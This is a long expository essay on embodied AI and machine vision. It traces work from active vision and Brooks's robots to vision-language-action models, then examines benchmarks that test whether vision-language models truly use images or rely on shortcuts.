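Looking again also makes a robot more reliable. Bajcsy and colleagues imagine a program that recognises knives correctly 90% of the time. That would be good enough to search photographs, but a robot that acted on every answer would reach for the wrong object one time in ten. If it checked from a second viewpoint and the errors were independent, both views would be wrong only one time in a hundred. In practice, the program may mistake the same shiny spoon for a knife from both viewpoints, so the benefit will be smaller.

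### Brooks's case against a full internal model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the argument much further in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Earlier robots had generally built an internal model from sensor data, used it to plan, and then moved. The best known was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. When told to push a block off a platform, Shakey could find a ramp, push the ramp to the platform, roll up it and push the block off. But it operated in a few rooms and corridors that contained only a small number of objects.

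Brooks thought researchers had been doing the hardest part themselves, by deciding which facts about a scene mattered before they gave a program a neat statement such as "a person can sit on a chair". He also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and survive than to get from those animals to human reasoning. This suggested to him that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could perceive and react.

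His alternative was to use "the world as its own model". A robot that needs to know where the table is should look at the table instead of relying on an internal copy that can go out of date. Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to movement. The lowest layer stopped the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, without any software signal that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something came between its fingers.

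This design avoids stale maps, but the world can serve as its own model only while the robot can sense it. Once somebody shuts the cupboard, the robot can't see which door the mug is behind, so it has to remember or open the cupboards one by one.

### From an instruction to a movement

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) keep Brooks's direct link between seeing and moving but replace his simple layers with a very large network. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the term in *RT-2*. They trained existing VLMs to output movements in the same way as words.

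RT-2 describes each movement with eight numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one sets how far the gripper opens, and one indicates whether the task is finished. RT-2 divides the range of each of the first seven numbers into 256 steps and assigns each step a token. If the range for forward movement were −10 to +10 centimetres, each step would cover about 0.8 millimetres, and moving 3 centimetres forward would be step 166. The model receives a picture and an instruction and outputs the tokens for a movement. The robot then makes the movement and takes another picture. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, repeated this cycle one to three times a second.

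RT-2 learned by imitation from demonstrations on 13 robots, which Google had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. The training program rewards the model for giving a high probability to the movement in the recording:

penalty = −ln π(a | o, ℓ)

Here a is the recorded movement, o is what the robot's sensors detected, ℓ is the instruction, and π is the probability the model gives that movement. ImageNet networks were trained with the same sort of penalty, but on labels instead of movements. The right movement, unlike a label, depends on where things are, so imitation penalises a network for ignoring layout, at least when layout affects the task. This is probably the best technical argument for learning from action.

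Brohan and colleagues also kept training the model on images and text from the web, and the robot could then follow instructions that its demonstrations did not cover. It could, for instance, place an object on a particular number or choose a rock as an improvised hammer. The web data helped the robot decide what to pick up, but its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data.

### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

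The company Physical Intelligence has developed this approach in a series of models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It works like this:

1. Cameras at the front, at the back and on both wrists take pictures. The model receives these along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink".
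2. The model writes the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in ten steps. It uses the same kind of noise removal as many video generators.
4. The robot follows the sequence at 50 commands a second. Each command has 18 or 19 numbers, which control the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
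5. The model looks at new pictures and repeats the process, choosing subtasks less often than movements.

If s is the subtask, the probability of the model choosing both a subtask and a sequence of movements is:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

The instruction ℓ affects the movements only through the subtask s. If the model chooses the wrong subtask, the arms may still carry it out well.

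The action expert can generate one good movement instead of averaging several, just as a video generator can show a leaf blowing in one of several possible directions. If half of the human operators reached round a glass on the left and half on the right, the average movement would hit the glass.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that had not appeared in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, with 10 trials per task in each home. The tasks often took two to five minutes. The robots made good progress on all three, but the scoring gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

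The researchers used mock homes for more controlled comparisons. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of different training examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so training in varied locations can make up for not training in a particular home.

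In another test, the robot had to pick up an object that someone had named and put it in the right place. Physical Intelligence gives the success rates for models trained without some of the data:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in homes | 57% | 31% |

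The two columns involve different objects, so the higher figure for new kinds does not mean that novelty helped. Comparisons within a column are more useful. Removing data from other robots lowered performance the most, even though those robots had different bodies. This result supports the fourth view. But the table understates what the web contributed, because every version started from a VLM already trained on web data.

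The team also had GPT-4, which had no robot training, choose subtasks for π0.5. This did worse than all the other methods in the comparison, while π0.5 did slightly better choosing its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and general models have since overtaken specialised VLAs in Playground's ranking of robot controllers, so its poor result may reflect the limits of older models more than the value of learning by acting.

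Later results come from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, calls carrying skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects the "holy grail" of robotics. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This standard is stricter than giving partial credit, but a household robot that fails at nearly half its tasks still needs supervision.

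Although VLAs act, they don't necessarily look in Bajcsy's sense. With π0.5, the robot's arm sometimes blocked the view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. A person would move the arm aside to see. A model trained to imitate has no separate goal of locating the spill, so it will do this only if the operators did it often enough in the recordings.

### Too few hours of robot data

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* announcement says that to match the competence of web-trained models, robots would have to collect data first-hand on every object, environment, task and situation. This is slow, since 13 robots each recording for eight hours every day would need about 26 years to accumulate the million hours of video that V-JEPA 2 trained on.

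Nobody has a complete count of robot data, partly because companies keep most of it private. DROID, a large public collection from 2024, has about 350 hours. Physical Intelligence trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on about 10,000 hours, and in November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is about 17 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, so hours alone can't explain why children are better at handling objects. Children also choose what to try next and feel the result, while most robot recordings show what an operator already knew how to do.

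One substitute is experience borrowed from elsewhere. π0.5 used only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, and 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training came from other sources. A later model, π0.7, also benefits from other robots' experience. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot with 80% success, although nobody had collected folding data on that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task with the same machine.

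Simulation can give robots far more practice, since a computer can run many copies of a robot at once and no real cup breaks when one is dropped. But simulated friction, cloth and liquids behave differently from real ones, so a grip that works in the simulator may slip in a real kitchen.

Robots can also learn from recordings of people. Without its dataset of human behaviour, the Figure model completed only 9% of the household trials. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn tasks from human video as they grow. But video does not record how hard a hand squeezes, and a two-fingered gripper cannot copy everything a hand does. These results also count slightly against the fourth view, because a robot that learns from recordings is learning partly by watching.

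A robot that learns by imitation is a little like the passive kitten, because someone else chose all the movements it learned from, although it does receive a record of the commands. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, also uses reinforcement learning to improve from its own experience on real tasks. π0.7 can learn from failed attempts too, because its training data includes labels for quality and speed. It also receives pictures of intermediate goals from a small world model, so it uses some of the third view's planning with predicted outcomes.

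General models reduce the amount of data a new job requires, but Physical Intelligence still expects customers to supply some. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots and adapt the company's latest models to them.

### Knowing a place without having acted there

People know a lot about places where they have never acted. Someone who has never been aboard a submarine can work out from a photograph which ladder leads to the hatch. Someone who has never had the use of their arms can know what a jar lid is for. General models lack a child's experience of handling objects, yet Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 87% of ERQA's questions about physical scenes.

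*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. It proposes that agents could act in software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence in general requires a body, but it is less helpful for scene understanding, because a database has no slippery surfaces or objects hidden behind other objects.

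Supporters of the fourth view reply that knowledge of unfamiliar places comes from experience elsewhere. The person looking at the submarine has climbed other ladders, and models learn from text and pictures made by people who have climbed them. This is plausible, but it weakens the fourth view considerably, because if a machine can learn from other people's actions, it doesn't have to act to learn most of what is generally true about kitchens.

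Acting is harder to replace when the question is about one particular kitchen, because no collection of recordings shows that this drawer sticks unless someone lifts it slightly. Black and colleagues list unfamiliar drawer handles among π0.5's persistent difficulties and note that the model sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. A person with a sticking drawer would pull, then lift and pull, and remember what worked. π0.5 uses little of its recent past, so even when it acts, it may learn nothing from the attempt.

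## Do models use the image, or guess from other cues?

Gemini 4 Argon's 87% on ERQA is evidence of scene understanding only if the model got its answers from the pictures. A familiar texture, a typical background or the wording of a question can also lead to the right answer. Researchers test for such shortcuts by making images where the usual cue is misleading, withholding the image, or requiring the model to point to its evidence.

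### Texture, viewpoint and background

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues at the University of Tübingen made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They produced 1,280 such images with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, and asked people and ImageNet networks to choose from 16 categories. Their measure was:

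shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In one test, people and neural networks labelled images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, leaving out answers that matched neither shape nor texture. People had a shape bias of about 96%. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, had one of 22%, so it was far more likely to go by texture and call the cat an elephant.

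The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The same architecture could therefore learn to use shape. It had relied on texture before because texture was enough to classify ordinary photographs.

Later networks are closer to people in how much they rely on shape. Google's ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion parameters, reached a shape bias of 87% in 2023. In VLMs, the bias depends partly on the question. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt.

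ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, tests for a different shortcut. Photographs on the internet tend to show chairs upright, in a dining room and from the front. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

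Much of that gap has since closed. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 only 32.6%. Google's CoCa reached 82.7% on ObjectNet in 2022. Training on more varied pictures evidently made recognition depend much less on the usual view. But the correct label for a chair lying on its back is "chair", so a network can do very well on ObjectNet without detecting that the chair has fallen over.

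### The horse and the grass

Captions also allow a shortcut, because the contrastive objective seldom requires a model to distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order. For a photograph of a horse grazing, a model that detects only "horse", "grass" and "eats" will pick the right caption, "the horse eats the grass". It would need to represent which is eating the other only if the batch also contained "the grass eats the horse", a caption people don't write.

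In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues used over 50,000 examples to test whether models that match images with captions, such as CLIP, use word order. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and the same caption with its nouns swapped, it was right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also shuffled the words of the captions in standard image-search tests. Scores fell only slightly, so models could do well on those tests with little use of word order. The researchers concluded that such models treat a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. Adding swapped captions to the training batches raised CLIP's accuracy on the noun-swap test from 59% to 81%.

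But this test also had a shortcut. Grass doesn't eat horses, so a model can reject the swapped caption without using the image. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 that models with no access to the images could beat VLMs on several tests of this kind by choosing the more plausible or fluent sentence. Some of the improvement to 81% may come from this shortcut.

Winoground, a test published by Tristan Thrush and colleagues in 2022, has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption is right for one photograph, so preferring one caption regardless of the photograph doesn't help. To pass an item on the strictest measure, the group score, a model must choose the right caption for each photograph and the right photograph for each caption. People scored 85.5%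 and CLIP scored 8%, below the 17% or so expected from giving each photograph-caption pair a random similarity score.

A model can score below chance here because it has an overall preference for one of the photographs. Suppose it gives these similarities:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Photograph B | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The model picks the right caption for both photographs. But for caption B, it scores photograph A higher than photograph B (0.29 to 0.26), so it fails the item.

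GPT-4V reached about 59% in 2023 when prompted to reason step by step. In 2025 Yinglun Zhu and colleagues argued that the group score understates models' ability. Their rule instead passes a model if the correct pairing has a higher total score than the wrong one. The model above passes, with 0.56 (0.30 + 0.26) for the correct pairing and 0.54 (0.29 + 0.25) for the wrong one. With a method based on this rule, GPT-4.1 exceeded the estimated human score. But the rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the photographs, a hint that nobody gets when looking round a kitchen.

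### Crossing lines and five-legged dogs

In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested VLMs on simple drawings that, unlike photographs, require almost no knowledge of the world. Their test, BlindTest, has seven tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross or judging whether two circles overlap. Four leading VLMs averaged 58%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%, while the researchers expected people to score 100%. The models were nearly perfect when the shapes were far apart, so they had understood the questions.

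The researchers then looked for the missing information inside open models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the visual encoder's output and return "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. The probes showed that the encoders' output contained enough information to solve the tasks, even though the complete models often answered wrongly. In those models, at least, the fault seemed to lie in how the language model used that information. Outsiders can't run the same check on Claude or GPT-4o because their internal vectors are not public.

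A model could pass most of BlindTest by taking one fact from the image and doing the rest in words. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, designed three tasks that require it to keep going back to the image:

- Comparing: the model decides whether a figure made of several shapes reappears in a second picture, possibly moved or rotated as a whole, or whether one of its parts has shifted.
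- Searching: each shape in a grid carries the name of another shape, and the model follows the trail for two to four steps and reports the last colour.
- Tracing: the model follows a wire from a port on a circuit board to the component at the other end.

The human baseline, apparently from one person, was 100% on the first two tasks and 99.5% on the third. On the standard comparing task, no model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 to 17 points higher when the parts of the figure were not touching, or when the figure had not been moved and the model could look for any difference. Both changes make the figure easier to describe in words.

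On the search task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored far above the 9% expected from guessing, but they did not recover from mistakes. About 30% of wrong turns lead to a label for a shape that isn't in the grid. A person would take this as a sign to go back, but Berman and Deng saw no model do so. Tracing wires was the hardest task, and the models tended to fall back on cues such as the wires' colours. The conference version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports similar failures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

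An Vo and colleagues showed in 2025 how strongly a model's expectations can override what is in a picture. They edited images, adding a leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted perfectly on the originals. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered images overall and about 2% on the altered animals. Most of the wrong answers were the correct count for the original image. Removing the background improved accuracy considerably, so the background apparently helped trigger the expected answer.

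These failures are no longer typical of the best models. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces the results Alibaba published with its model of that name in August 2026, including scores on "VLMsAreBiased", which appears to be the same test. Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.1% and Claude Fable 5 61.2%. Some of them still miss an extra leg fairly often, but far less than 98% of the time.

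### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of basic visual skills. It has 388 questions of 22 types, in four groups: telling similar things apart, following lines and paths, spatial perception, and completing patterns. The researchers began with about 100 images from children's textbooks and visual development tests, searched the web for similar ones, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on its answer. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three rubbish bins, and the model has to match each item to its bin.

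Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1% on the full test. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Results varied enormously between types of question:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Views of a 3D structure | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
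| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

There are only about 18 questions of each type on average, so small differences mean little. But Gemini scored 83.3% on one line-following task and 13.2% on another, which suggests that it had no general skill at tracing lines. In the bin puzzle, it switched to another line at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

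The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 at each of four ages. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the paper's chart: 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 45% on the same questions, ahead of the three-year-olds by about one question, and most other models scored below the three-year-olds. The test's name exaggerates how early children acquire these skills. Three-year-olds got more than half the questions wrong, so many of the skills, such as imagining folded paper, develop over years of childhood.

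Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn an image into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. A VLM's language model receives the encoder's vectors and can use them at every step, so this account isn't literally true. It may still describe what happens when a model writes out its reasoning about a maze as "left, then down, then left". But if words were the whole problem, a model that draws its answer should do well. The researchers tested image generators on 280 adapted questions. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the generators solved any of the mazes.

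### From 49.7% to 82%

Scores rose quickly after January. The table combines the original result with figures from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, Qwen's model card for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and the August results that Tabbit reproduces. Alibaba reported all the scores except the first. In the last column, the model could write and run programs to process the image.

| Model | Reported | Without code | With code |
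|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 49.7% | |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | August 2026 | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 82.0% | 91.3% |

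When they can use code, the best models score close to the adults. A program can solve a maze by marking the entrance, then every open pixel next to a marked one, and so on until the marks reach an exit. It can find the odd one out in a grid by subtracting each tile from its neighbours. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled its score this way, so it understood what most of the puzzles required and mainly had trouble extracting precise information from the image unaided. Using code is enough to solve the puzzles, but it is less helpful for a robot in a kitchen, because few questions about a kitchen can be answered with such simple rules for pixels.

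The scores without code are more informative about vision, and the rise from 49.7% to 82.0% is large. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that progress would probably need new architectures that keep visual information intact during reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% without code, against 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, although it has the same number of parameters and, according to Qwen, builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5. Better training is the most likely reason. Alibaba Cloud had already credited most of the gains in Qwen3.5's later training to reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks.

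It is harder to tell what models learned from the training. BabyVision's questions have been public since January and many of its images come from the web, so a developer could train a model on very similar puzzles without copying any of them. Chen and colleagues openly trained a small model on 1,400 such puzzles, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, though it got slightly worse at following lines. A large company can make far more examples.

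Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the BabyVision score rose by 37 points, but the score on ERQA, which asks about physical scenes, rose only from 62.5% to 65.5%, which is within sampling error for 400 questions. The score on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, rose by less than 2 points, though it had less room to rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 23 points lower than Qwen3.8-27B on BabyVision without code, but about 5 points higher on ERQA. Skill at BabyVision's puzzles therefore seems to have little to do with answering questions about real places, at least at this level.

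Models also score lower on newly written puzzles. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,391 puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The models averaged 41.3% to 70.9% on abstract puzzles and at most 78.2% on puzzles with realistic images, below people on both. VRIQ requires more abstract reasoning than BabyVision, so the lower scores alone don't show that anyone trained a model for BabyVision.

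### Taking the image away

A simpler check is to ask the questions without the pictures. Lin Chen and colleagues, who built the MMStar test in 2024, found that Google's Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the college-level questions in MMMU without seeing any image. Somebody who knows the subject can sometimes work out the answer from the question and its options alone. Another model did much better without images than the language model it was built from, probably because its visual training had included some of the test questions and it had memorised the answers.

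The difference between a model's accuracy with and without the image shows how much the image helps. In *Training a Qwen 3-8B Vision Bridge*, ryan-goodfire measured this difference for one small VLM on four tests. The image added 54.5 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs; 41.8 on POPE, which asks whether an object is present; and 26.9 on GQA, which includes relations between objects. It added only 1.6 on MMMU, so this model's MMMU score is almost no evidence of how well it understands images. A larger model might make better use of MMMU's diagrams.

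The ERQA+ group removed the questions that a model can answer without the image. This gets rid of shortcuts in the text but not those in the image. A model that names a boat from the water around it also fails without the image, so this check does not detect that shortcut.

### Pointing to the evidence

Researchers can ask a model to show which part of the image it is using. *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,500 multiple-choice questions that need up to three steps, such as finding "the round cup on my right, the one furthest away". The model must choose an answer and draw a box round the object. The box counts if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box 90 pixels wide and 30 pixels too far left just passes, because the two boxes share 60 pixels of width and together cover 120.

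| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and box |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 57.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 47.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 41.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 37.8% | 31.0% |

Across 37 models, an average of 59% of the correct answers came without an acceptable box. Lee and colleagues conclude that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Molmo2 answer through shortcuts without any spatial understanding. That conclusion is too strong, because giving the coordinates of a box is a separate skill, which some developers train for and others don't. A person who knew which cup was meant might also do badly if they had to type its coordinates from memory. The Molmo models are known for pointing at things, but they point with single dots, so Molmo2's 0.3% probably reflects the format more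 than its grounding.

The comparison is fairer for models that can draw boxes. Qwen3-VL-4B usually found the object when it chose the right answer, whereas Gemini 3 Pro failed to do so in over a third of cases. Models that can't draw boxes would be better tested by having them choose among numbered marks on the image, or by covering the object and checking whether the answer changes.

Half the questions ask about the scene from the viewpoint of someone in it. On the hardest of these, only 3 of the 37 models did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash got 6.9%, which is too low to be explained by guessing. It was probably using the image but answering from the camera's viewpoint, where left and right may be reversed, so at least some of the errors on this test come from misreading the layout in the image rather than ignoring it.

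### Encoder, language model or training data?

Researchers have three main explanations for these failures. The visual encoder may discard the information, the language model may not use what the encoder provides, or the training data may never have required either part to do better.

The evidence that the encoder causes models' mistakes is strongest for fine detail. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, although people see the difference at once. On questions about 150 such pairs, GPT-4V was right about both images in 38.7% of the pairs, while people were right about both in 95.7%. But the researchers found the pairs by comparing CLIP's summary vectors, and many VLMs use the vectors for all the image patches, which may still contain the difference.

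Lee and colleagues also favour better encoders, but their own results weaken the case for them. With step-by-step reasoning, InternVL-3.5 scored 5.2% on answers with boxes at 8 billion parameters and 27.4% at 38 billion, and the larger version has an encoder about 20 times the size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the two versions scored 9.4% and 9.7%, so the bigger encoder made practically no difference until the language model was reasoning at length.

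BlindTest's probes suggest that the problem lies in the language model rather than the encoder. Stephanie Fu and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that several open VLMs did much worse on visual tasks than their encoders did when tested directly. When Lee and colleagues trained only the language-model part of Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 examples, its score for answers with boxes rose from 31.0% to 53.8%, so the encoder must already have been supplying much of the necessary information. The gains on five outside tests were only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of what the model learned was specific to this kind of question.

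Better vision would not fix everything. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe a puzzle before solving it, and checked each description. If D means that the description is right and A that the answer is right:

P(A) = P(D) × P(A | D) + P(not D) × P(A | not D)

Suppose a model describes 80% of the puzzles correctly, solves 90% of those, and solves 40% of the rest. It solves 72% + 8% = 80% of all the puzzles. The 20% it gets wrong consists of 8% that it described correctly and 12% that it didn't. In the actual experiment, the strongest models failed on roughly 9–12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. This method works only for puzzles that can be described in words, so the researchers left out rotation and 3D shapes, where errors in vision probably matter most.

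Training data can cause either kind of fault. Geirhos changed only the pictures, Yuksekgonul added swapped captions, and both got large improvements from existing architectures. The improvement from Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B is consistent with this. On present evidence, data looks like the most important of the three, and the problem seems to appear most often as the language model making poor use of the encoder's output. That conclusion rests mainly on small open models and simple images.

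An experiment that separated the explanations would need a model whose weights are public and a program that generates new puzzles. It could go like this:

1. Train a simple probe to answer the puzzles from the encoder's output, and a second probe on randomly shuffled answers, to make sure that the first is not just memorising.
2. Repeat this at successive layers of the language model, to see whether the information disappears on the way.
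3. Starting from the same model each time, retrain only the encoder, only the language model, or both, and test the results on kinds of puzzle that the training left out.
4. Train two models from scratch that are identical except that one gets many more examples in which exact positions and relations matter.

If the probe fails and retraining the encoder helps most, the fault is in the encoder. If the probe succeeds and retraining the language model is enough to fix it, the fault is in the language model. The last step would show whether better data prevents the fault, wherever it occurs.

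Nobody outside Alibaba can run the probes on Qwen3.8-Max, because the downloadable version handles only text, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports. Qwen3.8-27B is available with its visual encoder, so running them on it and on Qwen3.6-27B would be a good start. The comparison could show whether the 37-point rise on BabyVision came from an encoder that keeps more of the image or from a language model that uses it better.

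## Can models build one layout from many views?

Unlike a puzzle, a room rarely fits in one picture. Someone who walks through a flat sees it in pieces, and has to join them before they can say which way the kitchen is from the bedroom. Psychologists call a description relative to the viewer egocentric ("the lamp is on my left") and one relative to the place allocentric ("the lamp is in the north-east corner"). To answer a question about an unseen viewpoint, a person or a model has to combine several egocentric views into one allocentric layout, then work out how it would look from there.

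### Three photographs and a question

Suppose someone stands in the middle of a square room, 2 metres from each wall, and takes three photographs, turning 90 degrees to the right after each one. The first faces north and shows a sofa straight ahead and a lamp at the right edge. The second shows the same lamp at the left edge, a desk straight ahead and a plant at the right edge. The third shows the plant at the left edge and a bookcase straight ahead. The question is: "You are standing at the desk, facing the lamp. What is behind you and to your left?"

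No photograph shows both the desk and the bookcase, but the lamp appears in the first two photographs and the plant in the last two. These shared objects are enough to place everything on one map. With the camera at (0, 0), and positions in metres east and north, the sofa is at (0, 2), the lamp at (2, 2), the desk at (2, 0), the plant at (2, −2) and the bookcase at (0, −2).

The next step is to look at this map from the desk. Let V be the viewer's position, P an object's position, f an arrow of length 1 in the direction the viewer faces, and r an arrow of length 1 pointing to the viewer's right. Then:

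distance ahead = (P − V)·f

distance to the right = (P − V)·r

The viewer at the desk faces north, so f is (0, 1) and r is (1, 0). For the bookcase, P − V is (−2, −2), and both results are −2. The bookcase is therefore 2 metres behind the viewer and 2 metres to the left.

A model can easily get this wrong in two ways. It may answer from the third photograph and put the bookcase in front, or it may mistake right turns for left turns and build a mirror image of the room, in which every distance is correct but the bookcase is behind the viewer and to the right. A SLAM system would avoid both errors by calculating where the camera was for each picture. A VLM has to do something equivalent in its vectors or in words, or else guess.

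### Rooms on video

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, tested this ability with 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Their test, VSI-Bench, has over 5,000 questions. Because the videos come from collections that include 3D scans, a program could generate most of the questions and calculate the answers. The questions are of eight types:

- how many objects of some kind there are
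- which of several objects is closest to another
- in which direction an object lies for someone who stands at one thing and faces another
- which turns to make on a route
- how big an object is
- how big the room is
- how many metres apart two objects are
- in what order objects appeared

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. The best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45% on the full test. People's scores varied widely by type of question. They scored 94% to 100% on counting, order and layout, so they must have averaged only about 50% on the three types that require a measurement. Gemini came much closer to people on those three. A model could therefore match people's overall score by estimating metres better than they do, and still be unable to find its way around a home.

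The researchers asked Gemini to explain 163 of its wrong answers and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning. The rest came from misrecognising objects or from faults in language and logic. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a window. The question was which way someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn to face the window. The correct answer was left, but Gemini answered "right", following the movement of the camera.

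When Yang and colleagues told Gemini to reason step by step in words, its average score fell by about 4 points, although the same instruction slightly improved its score on a general video test. Having Gemini first map the objects on a 10 × 10 grid raised its accuracy on questions about which object is closest from 46% to 56%. It scored 66% when the researchers supplied a correct grid, and 78% when the correct grid was 20 × 20.

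All of these percentages are even numbers, which suggests they are based on 50 questions. If so, Gemini got five more questions right with its own map, which could be luck. It got 16 more right with the correct 20 × 20 grid, which is much harder to attribute to luck and implies that Gemini could use a good map but had trouble making one. The finding about reasoning in words is also two years old. Later models have had a lot of training in reasoning, and step-by-step answers already helped every early model on ERQA.

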